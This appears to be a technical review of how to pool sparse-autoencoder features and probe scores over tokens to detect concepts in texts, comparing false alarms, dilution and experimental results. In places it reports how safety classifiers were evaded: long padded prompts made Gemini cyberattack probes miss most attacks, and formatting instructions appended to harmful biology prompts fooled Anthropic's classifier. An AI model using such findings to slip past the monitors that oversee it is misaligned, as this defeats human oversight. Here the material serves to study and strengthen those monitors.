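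Even where the standard assumption holds, one false positive on a token can mislabel a whole text. If a detector wrongly fires on one token in every 100-token text that lacks the concept, it misclassifies all of those texts despite being right about 99% of their tokens. Carbonneau and colleagues mention one source of such errors, paragraphs that use an analogy and so borrow words from another subject. A text comparing a politician to a guard dog, for instance, could activate a dog feature.

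### False alarms grow with length

Suppose a feature fires spuriously on any given token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. A text of $T$ tokens escapes a false alarm only if every token does, which has probability $(1-p)^T$. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

For $p = 0.001$, this is about 9.5% at 100 tokens, 39% at 500 and 86% at 2,000. The formula is a special case of noisy-or pooling, which *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) describes. Noisy-or treats each instance's score as a probability $p_t$ and gives the bag the score $1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$.

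Real firings are not independent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found that in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, after a feature fires in a natural document, later hidden states stay more aligned with its direction than average. The alignment faded faster in sequences spliced from sentences in different documents, and its duration varied widely between features. The paper measured projections rather than directly counting repeated firings, but the result makes clusters of firings likely.

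Clustering lowers the number of texts with a false alarm, because several spurious firings land in the same text. If the firings come in runs of $c$ tokens on average, a text contains about $Tp/c$ runs, and the probability of a false alarm is roughly $1 - e^{-Tp/c}$. With $p = 0.001$ as before and $c = 10$, a 2,000-token text has an 18% chance of a false alarm, compared with 86% without clustering.

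Firings can also cluster by type of text. Suppose a feature fires spuriously on 1% of tokens in legal documents and nowhere else, and one text in ten is legal. The average rate is still 0.001 per token, but the share of texts with a false alarm is 6.3% at 100 tokens and can't exceed 10%, however long the texts are. Fewer texts have false alarms, but the errors are more misleading because nearly every long legal text will seem to contain the concept.

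One could require at least two active tokens per document, as Jiang and colleagues' formula for comparing datasets does. If false firings are independent and each token has probability $p = 0.001$ of one, this lowers the false alarm rate from 9.5% to 0.5% at 100 tokens, but only from 86% to 59% at 2,000. Requiring a second active token adds little protection when false firings come in runs.

### Dilution and accumulation

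Mean pooling has the opposite weakness, because it dilutes a concept that appears in only a small part of a long text. If the feature has value $v$ on the $k$ tokens where the concept occurs and zero elsewhere, its mean over a text of $T$ tokens is $kv/T$. Twenty tokens at 5 give a mean of 1.0 in a text of 100 tokens but 0.05 in one of 2,000. A text with a value of 0.1 at every token and no clear instance of the concept would score twice as high as the 2,000-token text.

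*Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes both failures for images of tissue. The mean can hide a few tumour cells among many healthy regions, and the maximum produces a false positive when a single healthy region has a high score. Dilution can also slow the training of a detector through the pooling rule. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) studies detectors of factual errors in model answers and proves that if only $s$ of $T$ tokens carry a signal, the squared size of the training gradient is larger under the maximum than under the mean by a factor of order $(T/s)^2$.

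Summing a feature's activations over all tokens prevents irrelevant tokens from diluting strong activations, but it also adds up weak background activations. Suppose a feature averages 0.02 per token on irrelevant text. A 100-token text in which ten tokens activate the feature at 3 has a sum of about 31.8, while a 2,000-token text without the concept reaches 40 and ranks higher.

Clavié and colleagues take the square root of each sum, which narrows the gap to 5.6 against 6.3 but can't change the order. They then apply BM25, a standard formula from text search. Apart from a factor for how rare the feature is, and another for its weight in the query, a feature with transformed value $w$ contributes

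$$\frac{w\,(k_1 + 1)}{w + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{L}{\bar{L}}\right)}$$

where $L$ is the document's length and $\bar{L}$ the average length. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repeated evidence stops adding to the score, and $b$ controls the penalty for length. With $k_1 = 1.2$, $b = 0.75$ and an average length of 1,000 tokens, the short text scores 2.06 and the long one 1.65, so the text with the concept comes first.

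Google DeepMind ran into these length effects while building detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used short prompts both to train probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash and to set their thresholds. They then tested the probes on very long prompts padded with code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

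| Probe's pooling rule | False alarms, short → long | Missed attacks, short → long |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% → 0.5% | 13.69% → 99.13% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 1.12% → 82.14% | 9.51% → 0% |
| Attention weights | 0.3% → 0% | 9.98% → 87.88% |
| Maximum over 10-token weighted means | 0.7% → 1.23% | 8.58% → 3.03% |

The probes in the first two rows fail in the directions that the formulas predict, although these probes differ in more than their pooling and none of them reads SAE features. The paper says that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs, but in its results the attention probe raised almost no false alarms and missed most attacks.

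Dilution explains that pattern. If one token's exponential $e^{q \cdot x_t}$ is 148 times that of every other token, that token receives 60% of the weight among 100 tokens and 0.15% among 100,000. Kramár and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training an attention probe on long prompts as well. This cut the probe's miss rate on long attacks to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much.

### Comparing texts of different lengths

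The cleanest way to control for length is to compare texts of similar length. Agarwal cut most passages to between 300 and 500 tokens. For seven concepts, such as hedging and negation, the negative example is the same passage with the words that signal the concept removed or replaced, and the two versions may differ by at most 25 tokens. Toxic and deferential language needed exceptions because examples of them are often very short. A quick test for existing data is to score each text by its length alone. If length separates texts with the concept from texts without it, a high AUROC for the sum or the maximum may be partly due to length.

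An upper limit on length, like the one Jiang and colleagues worked with, doesn't make the texts in two datasets equally long. If one model writes longer answers than another, more features will pass any fixed threshold somewhere in its answers. It is therefore important that Jiang and colleagues separately checked the resulting hypotheses with a language model.

When texts can't be matched, fixed windows help, provided that one compares windows with windows. Taking the maximum in each window and then the maximum of those results just gives the maximum of the whole text again. One can instead report the share of windows in which the feature passes its threshold, or average within each window before taking the maximum:

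$$a_j(s) = \max_t\ \frac{1}{w} \sum_{i=0}^{w-1} f_{t+i,j}$$

With windows of two tokens, feature 3's means are 0.35, 0.5 and 0.63, so the result is 0.63. With ten-token windows, an isolated spurious value of 5 counts as only 0.5, while a run of ten tokens at 3 still counts as 3. The last row of the Gemini table uses a weighted version of this rule. The window should be about as long as the passages one wants to find, because averaging shrinks a genuine one-token mention as much as a spurious one. It is also better to run the whole text through the model before windowing the feature values, because cutting the text first would remove context.

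The third option is to set a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. If errors on different tokens are independent, keeping false alarms at 1% for texts of $T$ tokens requires a per-token error rate of $p \approx 0.01/T$, which is one token in 10,000 for a 100-token text and one in 200,000 for a 2,000-token text. If raising the threshold by 1 halves the number of spurious firings, the longer text needs a threshold about 4.3 higher, since $2^{4.3} \approx 20$. In practice, it is safer to collect texts without the concept, group them by length, and choose the threshold that gives 1% false alarms in each group, because this accounts for errors that cluster within a text. Estimating a 1% rate takes several hundred texts per group.

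### Pooling the pieces of one word

Getting one value per word also requires choosing a pooling rule. Suppose tokens 3 and 4 of the toy text are two pieces of one word. Feature 3's value for that word is 1.0 using the first piece or the maximum, 0.26 using the last piece, and 0.63 using the mean. The choice can also change the value for the whole text. The mean over its three words is 0.57 with first pieces and 0.32 with last pieces, compared with 0.49 over tokens. But taking the maximum within words and then across them gives the same result as taking it once over all tokens, and the same is true of sums.

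Bondielli and colleagues used the first token of each word in their study of parts of speech. This is a doubtful choice for words split into several tokens, because the model has not yet processed the rest of the word at that point. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the combined representation of a split word forms at its last token, in the early to middle layers.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how this happens by splitting words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole and comparing the hidden state at the last piece with that of the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, attention in an early layer carries a signal from the first piece to the last, where the MLP block combines it with the last piece's own vector. In words of up to six pieces, the middle pieces pass the signal along. This happened within the first 6% to 30% of layers in twelve models from eight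 families.

The process sometimes fails. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" barely changed the model's next-word predictions, but when the split was "advance" and "d", the model seemed to treat the "d" as the start of a new word. The experiment could not include words that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no intact version to compare with.

Older evidence from models that attend in both directions also favours the last piece for grammar. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) trained classifiers to identify the case of Finnish nouns, which the ending usually marks. With a multilingual BERT model, the classifiers were 33.0% accurate using the first piece and 90.7% accurate using the last. The first piece did badly even though BERT's attention lets it draw on the rest of the word, which causal attention does not allow. The choice of piece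 made little difference for recognising names.

This problem probably affects Bondielli and colleagues' results only to a limited extent, because their corpus is English. The two tokenizers that Ács and colleagues used split only 14% and 17% of English words, compared with 67% and 53% of Finnish words. For a causal model, the last piece of a word is a better default than the first, and the maximum over all the pieces is a reasonable alternative when a feature might fire on any of them.

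## Pooling rules compared in experiments

The formulas predict where each pooling rule should fail, but only experiments can show which rule works best on real text. Few studies have varied the pooling rule alone. Most also pool every feature in the dictionary, or about a hundred of them, into one vector per text and train a classifier on those vectors. The classifier can make up for one badly pooled feature by relying on others, so the results apply only loosely to reading a single feature.

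### Harmful prompts at Anthropic

In Anthropic's 2024 study of classifiers for prompts about biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic prompts and on prompts written by people. They used either each feature's value at the last token or its maximum over the prompt as input. With the maximum, the feature-based classifiers beat classifiers trained on hidden states on every synthetic test set. On the human-written prompts, the last token worked better.

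The team was not sure why, but suggested two reasons. Taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using the last token does, so it has more chances to fit quirks of the training data. The synthetic prompts also contained such quirks. One feature fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a required word count. In three of the synthetic sets it fired on 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless, and the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. Removing the feature lowered the classifier's performance on several synthetic sets but made no difference on the human-written prompts.

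The team then added formatting instructions to the end of 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier rated almost all of them harmless. The classifier trained on hidden states made the same mistake. These results confirm that the training data contained a misleading pattern, but they don't show that using the maximum makes a classifier depend on that pattern more than using the last token does. Training both versions on human-written prompts would be a better test. If the maximum still performed worse, overfitting to synthetic text could not be the explanation.

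Pooled features had a clearer advantage over hidden states on a synthetic dataset translated into other languages and encodings, such as Korean and base64. The feature-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this dataset, compared with 0.90 for hidden states.

### Summing and binarising

Bricken and colleagues also trained small decision trees on the features. In the tree they show, every threshold was close to zero, so the tree only checked whether each feature had fired. Binarising applies the same idea to the whole pooled vector:

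$$b_j(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j(s) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This discards how strongly each feature fired and keeps only which features fired.

Gallifant and colleagues tested their summed features with and without top-N selection, and with and without binarising at $\theta = 1$. Keeping 50 coefficients per token worked better than keeping 20, and binarising after selection could make results worse. Their default skips selection and binarises the sum of all the coefficients. It did about as well as the best version with selection, though selection without binarising was slightly better on some tasks.

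They report that the default beat both word counts and a classifier trained on the last token's hidden state. The size of the advantage varies between their own comparisons. When they varied the amount of training data for toxicity detection, the binarised features had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, against 0.80 to 0.85 for hidden states. But their layer-by-layer results for toxicity in five languages show almost no difference:

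| Layer | Gemma 2 9B, features | Gemma 2 9B, hidden states | Chat version, features | Chat version, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

The feature classifier and the hidden-state classifier both average 0.768 over the six cells. The comparison favours the features, which are pooled from every token, while the hidden-state classifier uses only the last one. Any advantage of the features could therefore come from using more of the text rather than from the dictionary. Testing this would require pooling the hidden states over all tokens too.

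The threshold of 1 is also hard to apply to other dictionaries, because feature values have no natural unit, and to longer texts, because sums grow with length. A feature with a background level of 0.02 per token passes the threshold in any text of more than 50 tokens, whatever the text is about.

### Pooled features against an attention probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a fairer comparison between features and hidden states. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from whether a headline appeared on the front page to whether one sentence entails another. Most experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and read only the last token. The feature-based classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained five standard classifiers on the hidden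 states.

To measure whether features add anything, they imagined a practitioner who trains every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new data. Adding feature-based classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average score, and did not help when training data was scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the features usually did worse than a linear probe. Anthropic found the opposite on translated prompts, though its study covered only one subject and its dictionary had been trained on a large amount of biology text.

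Because Anthropic had pooled over all tokens, Kantamneni and colleagues then also tried taking each feature's maximum across all tokens. The features outperformed a linear probe on the last hidden state on 2.2% of datasets when read at the last token, and on 19.6% when the maximum was used.

The probe was still limited to one token, so this result is weaker evidence for pooled features than it appears. Anthropic had tried to make the comparison fair by also taking the maximum of every coordinate of the hidden state. But the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, so the maximum of any one may not reflect a property of the text.

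The team therefore trained an attention probe on the hidden states. It weights the tokens as in the attention pooling of the previous section, but averages $v \cdot x_t$, where $v$ is a second learned vector, instead of a feature's values. For both the features and the hidden states, the team could now use either the last token or the whole text, whichever did better on validation data. The features' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

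The paper's text mentions 60 datasets for this experiment, but the detailed results cover 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five datasets. The average AUROC over the 46 datasets is more informative. The feature rows below use 128 features from a dictionary with about 408 active features per token.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
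|---|---|
| Attention probe on hidden states | 0.940 |
| Linear probe on the last hidden state | 0.934 |
| Features, maximum | 0.924 |
| Features, last token | 0.919 |
| Features, mean | 0.876 |

The features score lowest under every pooling rule. This agrees with AxBench, where a linear probe also beat the best single feature. The maximum scores only slightly higher than the last token on average. It scored higher on 21 datasets and lower on 20, with five ties. The mean scores far lower than both.

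Kantamneni and colleagues also found that binarising made the pooled features worse, which seems to contradict Gallifant's result, but the two studies tested different rules. Kantamneni and colleagues binarised the maximum at a threshold of 1, while Gallifant's default binarises the sum. A sum is never smaller than the maximum of the same non-negative values, so the same threshold removes more features when applied to the maximum. They also kept only 128 features, while Gallifant's default kept the whole dictionary. With tens of thousands of features, many weak yes-or-no signals can add up, and the exact strength of each matters less. Neither study shows whether binarising helps in general.

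A detector that reads only the last token can separate two classes of text merely by how the files end, as one of the 113 tasks shows. The task was to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people, and a feature that fires mainly on punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The team looked at the final tokens and found that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Taking the maximum activation across tokens is less exposed to this flaw, because nearly every text contains a full stop somewhere.

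### Search engines

*Latent Terms* scores summed features with BM25 to rank documents by how well they match a search query. Clavié and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 features, with 16 active per token, on the final hidden states of models built for search. Replacing the sum with the maximum made results consistently but only slightly worse.

This is one of the few comparisons in which only the pooling rule changed, but its result may not carry over to other uses. BM25 is designed for word counts, and a sum behaves like one because it grows each time a feature fires. The same features work well with BM25 but not with a plain dot product between the query and document vectors. A classifier that learns its own weights might not do better with sums than with other pooling rules.

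The overall results show when features are worth using for search at all. On BEIR, a collection of 15 search benchmarks, the scores were as follows, with 1 for a perfect ranking of the top ten results:

| Search model | Its usual scoring | Summed features with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

Summed features did better than the single vector into which Contriever and Nomic normally compress each document, though only barely for Nomic. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps one vector for every token and compares these vectors directly, and it lost accuracy when features replaced them. So summed features can recover information that a single vector loses, but they still lose some of the information in the separate tokens.

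The contrast is sharper on LIMIT, a benchmark that is very hard for single-vector retrieval but easy for word matching. Contriever retrieved 2.7% of the relevant documents in its top 20 results with its usual scoring and 51.0% with summed features. BM25 on the words themselves retrieved 94.9%, so there is still no reason to use features for exact-word search.

SPLARE, which Formal and colleagues presented in 2026, takes another route. As Clavié and colleagues describe it, SPLARE also uses a dictionary's features as its vocabulary, but then trains the whole system on search data. This gave moderate but consistent improvements over the same training with the language model's ordinary vocabulary. The training follows SPLADE, an older method that gives each vocabulary entry $j$ the weight

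$$w_j = \max_t\ \log\big(1 + \text{ReLU}(z_{t,j})\big)$$

where $z_{t,j}$ is the score the model gives that entry at token $t$. SPLADE therefore uses the maximum and still performs well, which does not conflict with the preference for sums in *Latent Terms*. During training, SPLADE can learn to make one strong value carry the evidence. The dictionaries in *Latent Terms* never saw a search task, so useful evidence may remain spread over several weak values.

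### Exploring collections of text

Jiang and colleagues wanted to discover unexpected properties of large text collections and had no labels to train on. They took each feature's maximum activation over a document and, for three of their four tasks, binarised it.

The first task was to compare datasets by how often each feature appears in them. The published formula counts a feature as present in a document only if it is active on more than one token, but the appendix requires only one, so the exact rule is unclear. In the test with known differences, the features scored 0.80 on tones and 0.75 on film genres, while GPT-5 scored 0.78 and 0.90 when it read the datasets directly. On real data, the team compared answers to the same prompts from five generations of OpenAI models. A language model confirmed several of the trends the features suggested, including that models from GPT-4.1 onwards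 offer personalised follow-ups.

The main advantage was that the method processed fewer tokens than two alternatives the team built. In both alternatives, a language model reads pairs of answers and describes how they differ. One then summarises the descriptions, while the other clusters them. The table gives the token count for each method.

| Comparison | Features | Model with summaries | Model with clusters |
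|---|---|---|---|
| One leading model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Answers with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

Using features took about two to eight times fewer tokens. The saving is largest in the first row because the team could reuse each answer's features in every comparison, whereas the language model had to process the answers again each time. Token counts are only a rough guide to cost because the models have different prices per token. In the first row, 2.4 million of the 3.5 million tokens went through Llama 3.3 70B to compute features, while the alternatives mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

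The second task was to find pairs of features that appear together more often than chance would predict. The team measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i\, p_j}}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of documents that contain each feature, and $p_{ij}$ is the share that contains both. The score is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only appear together. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the team kept only pairs with a high score and dissimilar labels. They hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Using the features, the team recovered the planted correlations, while a language model found them only some of the time, depending on how the team shuffled the texts. In a collection of internet comments, features for offensive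 language tended to appear with features for race, gender and religion.

These scores depend heavily on when a feature counts as present. Suppose two features each appear in 10 of 1,000 documents and appear together in 8. Their NPMI is 0.91. If one of them also fires weakly in 90 unrelated documents, the NPMI drops to 0.43, below the cut-off of 0.6 the team used in one test. A higher binarisation threshold could remove the weak firings and restore the correlation.

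For the third task, clustering, the team measured the similarity of two documents as the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. A user can choose what the clusters should be about by restricting which features are counted. For solutions to school maths problems, the team kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". This grouped the solutions by how they were written, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". Ordinary text embeddings, which represent each text as one dense vector, grouped them by subject, such as money or time.

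However, the clusters by reasoning style were less distinct. Using only the cluster descriptions, a language model sorted between 55% and 75% of solutions correctly for the three clusters shown, compared with 42%, 94% and 98% for the embedding clusters. The similarity measure also penalises differences in length. If a short document has 40 active features and a long one has the same 40 plus 160 others, their similarity is only 0.2.

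For the fourth task, searching for texts with a given property, the team kept the maxima instead of binarising them. Overall, the features matched or beat the other search methods on six collections of 10,000 texts each. They helped most with properties that are present in a text but not stated in it. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned one in which a model kept repeating the same French phrase.

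None of these results shows that the maximum was the right choice. Jiang and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and say that their method of combining features over tokens still needs better benchmarking. Taking the sum instead might have changed the search results, as it did slightly in *Latent Terms*.

### Hidden states without a dictionary

Experiments that pool hidden states directly can help show which effects come from pooling and which from the dictionary. The broadest is *POOLBENCH*, in which Agarwal trained a separate linear probe for each pooling rule. These are some of the average AUROCs over all concepts and models:

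| Rule | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical, a rule based on windows | 0.780 |
| Weights from the model's attention | 0.770 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.770 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 |
| Random selection of tokens | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.502 |

The top-ranked rules differ little in score. A random selection did as well as the last token, which suggests that many of these concepts can be detected throughout a passage. The last token's score also varied more between models, from 0.777 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.751 on Mistral-7B. The maximum ranked low, but this is weak evidence about features because the maximum was taken over each coordinate of the hidden state.

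Some concepts showed larger effects than the average over all 17. On concepts of medium difficulty, such as toxicity and frustration, the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The method used to compute a concept's direction mattered more than the pooling rule. In a separate comparison of these methods, the best beat the worst by 0.147 on average, about nine times the average gap between the hierarchical rule and the last token.

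The results for the hardest concepts look suspicious. Agarwal describes them as close to chance, but causation averaged 0.389, hedging 0.405 and contrast 0.408. With about 700 training passages per class, scores this far below 0.5 mean that the probes ranked negative passages above positive ones more often than not. This could be because the negative examples for these concepts are near-copies of the positive ones. If a positive passage was in the training data and its near-copy was in the test data, a probe that had learned the passage's topic would wrongly score the copy as positive. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split would test this. Until someone does, the results for the easier concepts are a better basis for comparing pooling rules.

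Hazenoot and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each rule, on single sentences from company reports and news articles. The last token gave the best accuracy on environmental topics (95.1%), and the maximum gave the best on social (92.2%) and governance topics (86.4%). These results came from different models, and the margins are small. The choice of rule may not matter much for texts as short as a sentence.

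The choice of pooling rule matters more when the rule changes after training, as it did for the truthfulness and sentiment directions trained on the last token in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The truthfulness texts were answers to trivia-style questions, and the sentiment texts were the first 120 words of Yelp reviews. The middle column gives the change in AUROC when the same direction scores every token and the highest score is used. The right-hand column gives the change when the team fitted a new direction to the averaged hidden states.

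| Concept and model | Last token | Same direction, maximum | New direction, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

Hidden states in the middle of a text have a different mean and spread from those at the end. A direction fitted at the end can therefore give earlier tokens high scores for reasons unrelated to the concept, and taking the maximum selects those scores. Fitting a new direction to averaged hidden states avoided most of the loss. The gains for sentiment were too small to be statistically reliable, but they make sense because a review usually expresses its opinion throughout. Fitting a direction to averages and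 scoring with the maximum, another mismatch, never beat using the last token either.

### Why the best rule changes

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from where in the text the evidence sits. The individual datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues make this visible, because the model, the dictionary and the number of features stay the same and only the pooling rule and the task change:

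| Task | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these physics answers true? | 0.854 | 0.656 | 0.790 |
| How do two sentences relate logically? | 0.807 | 0.658 | 0.742 |
| Does this tweet express happiness? | 0.759 | 0.813 | 0.853 |
| Is this hate speech? | 0.674 | 0.735 | 0.788 |

In the first two tasks, the model doesn't have the information it needs until it has processed nearly the whole text. In a similar science task from the same collection, each text is a question followed by an answer, so with causal attention, information about whether the answer is right can exist only at the end. The mean mixes this information with values from many tokens that come too early to be informative, and the maximum may pick up stronger but irrelevant values from the question. When the task is to detect happiness in a tweet or the presence of a slur, however, the relevant word can come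 anywhere, and by the last token the model may be representing something else, such as what is likely to come next.

The same reasoning fits the other results. *Latent Terms* ranks whole documents by subject, and a document tends to mention its subject many times, which favours summing. The concepts in *POOLBENCH* include many aspects of style that run through a whole passage, which favours averaging. The same reasoning could also explain Anthropic's result without assuming overfitting, if the purpose of the human-written prompts was clear only from the full text, but nobody has tested this.

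The effect of a poor match depends on text length, so a rule that works well on short texts may fail on long ones. Most of these experiments used short texts, with at most 1,024 tokens in Kantamneni's tasks and usually 300 to 500 in *POOLBENCH*. At those lengths, rules such as the mean and the last token often differ by only a few hundredths of AUROC. On the very long prompts in the Gemini experiments of the previous section, the mean missed almost every attack and a sum of maxima raised false alarms on most harmless prompts.

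It also matters whether the detector was fitted under the same pooling rule. A single published feature is fitted to a rule only when someone picks it from thousands of candidates and sets its threshold, because the dictionary learned from one token at a time. If someone chose the feature because its maximum separates two sets of texts, its mean may not separate them, and a threshold set for the maximum is meaningless for a sum.

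With a few hundred labelled texts, it is safest to repeat the selection and reset the threshold for each pooling rule, choose between the rules on validation texts, and train an attention probe on the same data for comparison. Without labels, one can at least rank the texts under two rules, such as the maximum and the mean, and read those whose ranks change most.

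## Averaging a passage before encoding it

The pooling rules so far encode each token and then combine the coefficients. Another method averages a passage's hidden states and encodes the average once. This gives the passage a single sparse code, and the number of active features doesn't grow with the passage's length.

A linear probe's score for the average hidden state equals the average of its scores for the tokens. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear because it sets most pre-activations to zero, so averaging the hidden states before encoding gives a different code from averaging the tokens' codes afterward.

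### Why the order matters

In the four-token example, the mean hidden state is $(0.975, 0.45)$. The ReLU encoder gives:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode, then average | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.49 |
| Average, then encode | 0.475 | 0 | 0.445 |

Averaging before encoding removes feature 2. Its value is 0.7 at token 3, but its pre-activations at the other three tokens are negative and pull the average down to $-0.05$. Encoding first replaces those negative values with zeros, so they don't offset the 0.7.

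With ReLU, averaging first can lower a feature's value but never raise it. The pre-activation of the mean state is the mean of the tokens' pre-activations, and ReLU is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,j}\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max(0,\ p_{t,j})$$

Let $P$ be the sum of the positive pre-activations divided by $T$, and $N$ the total size of the negative ones divided by $T$. Encoding first gives $P$ and averaging first gives $\max(0, P - N)$, so the gap is the smaller of $P$ and $N$. Features that fire on only a few tokens are therefore most affected. Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 3 at 10 tokens of a 100-token passage and $-0.5$ at the other 90. Then $P = 0.3$ and $N = 0.45$, so averaging first removes the feature. It would have to fire on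 at least 15 tokens to remain active.

The guarantee does not hold for encoders with a threshold, because a function that jumps from zero to $\theta$ is not convex. For example, suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 0.5 and pre-activations of 0.4 and 0.7 at two tokens. Encoding first gives an average of $(0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35$, while averaging first gives 0.55, because the 0.4 is no longer set to zero.

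TopK can even activate a feature that fired on none of the tokens. With $k = 1$, the toy encoder keeps only feature 1 for the hidden state $(2, 0)$ and only feature 2 for $(0, 2)$. The mean of the two states is $(1, 1)$, which gives features 1, 2 and 3 pre-activations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so the encoder keeps only feature 3. Someone reading this code would conclude that the passage contained a third concept rather than a mixture of the first two.

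### Feature extraction before and after pooling

Fujikawa and Sato compared the two orders in their detectors of factual errors in model answers. Each detector has a small ReLU layer that computes up to 256 features and a linear layer that produces the score. They trained one version that computes the features before pooling over tokens and another that pools the hidden states first. The table shows each version's AUROC, averaged over three language models and four question-answering datasets.

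| Pooling rule | Pool first | Compute features first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.870 | 0.869 |
| Maximum | 0.862 | 0.888 |

Computing features before taking the maximum improved results in all twelve combinations, by 0.007 to 0.057, but computing them before taking the mean never changed the result by more than 0.002. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve combinations when applied to hidden states, but better in all twelve when applied to features.

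The order of averaging and encoding may still matter with an SAE. Fujikawa and Sato trained a separate network for each order, so the features could adapt to their input, whereas a published dictionary has fixed weights. They also trained the features on labelled answers, which averaged only 6 to 35 tokens, and did not require the features to be sparse.

### Dictionaries trained on averages

The obvious remedy is to train the dictionary on averages. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) did this on a small scale, with 256 features for GPT-2 Medium. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, studied the approach in much more detail. They worked with chat conversations and averaged over one turn, meaning one message by the user or the assistant:

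$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t, \qquad L = \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{x}(\bar{x}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}(\bar{x})$ is the reconstruction of the average. The rest of the SAE can stay the same, since an average of hidden states has as many entries as a single hidden state. Their main dictionary, for layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, has 32,768 features, about 128 of them active per turn. They trained it on about 1.6 million assistant turns. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE of the same size on the 266 million tokens in those turns.

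Der and colleagues expected averaging to act as a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones. Much of a hidden state concerns the current token and what comes next, and this part changes at every position. Topic and tone change slowly, so the average should keep more of them.

Older studies support this idea. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, treated each coordinate of BERT's hidden states as a signal over the tokens and split it into waves of different frequencies. The lowest-frequency term is proportional to the mean. A topic classifier did best on the lowest frequency band alone, clearly better than on the unfiltered states. For identifying parts of speech, the highest of the five bands worked best, though not as well as the unfiltered states. *Spectral Probing* (2022), which learned the filters instead of fixing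 them in advance, also found that tasks about whole sequences rely on low frequencies. Tasks about single tokens used a broad range that included some low frequencies, probably because context helps with ambiguous words.

### Averages in an ordinary dictionary

Der and colleagues measured how well each dictionary reconstructs both kinds of input. They divided the average squared reconstruction error over the test set by the average squared length of the inputs, so a dictionary that always returned zeros would have an error of 1.

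| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The ordinary SAE's relative error more than doubles when it encodes an average. Part of the increase could come from how the error is measured. An average tends to be shorter than the hidden states that go into it, so the same absolute error gives a larger relative error. The dictionary trained on averages does worse on single tokens than returning zeros would, with an error of 1.799.

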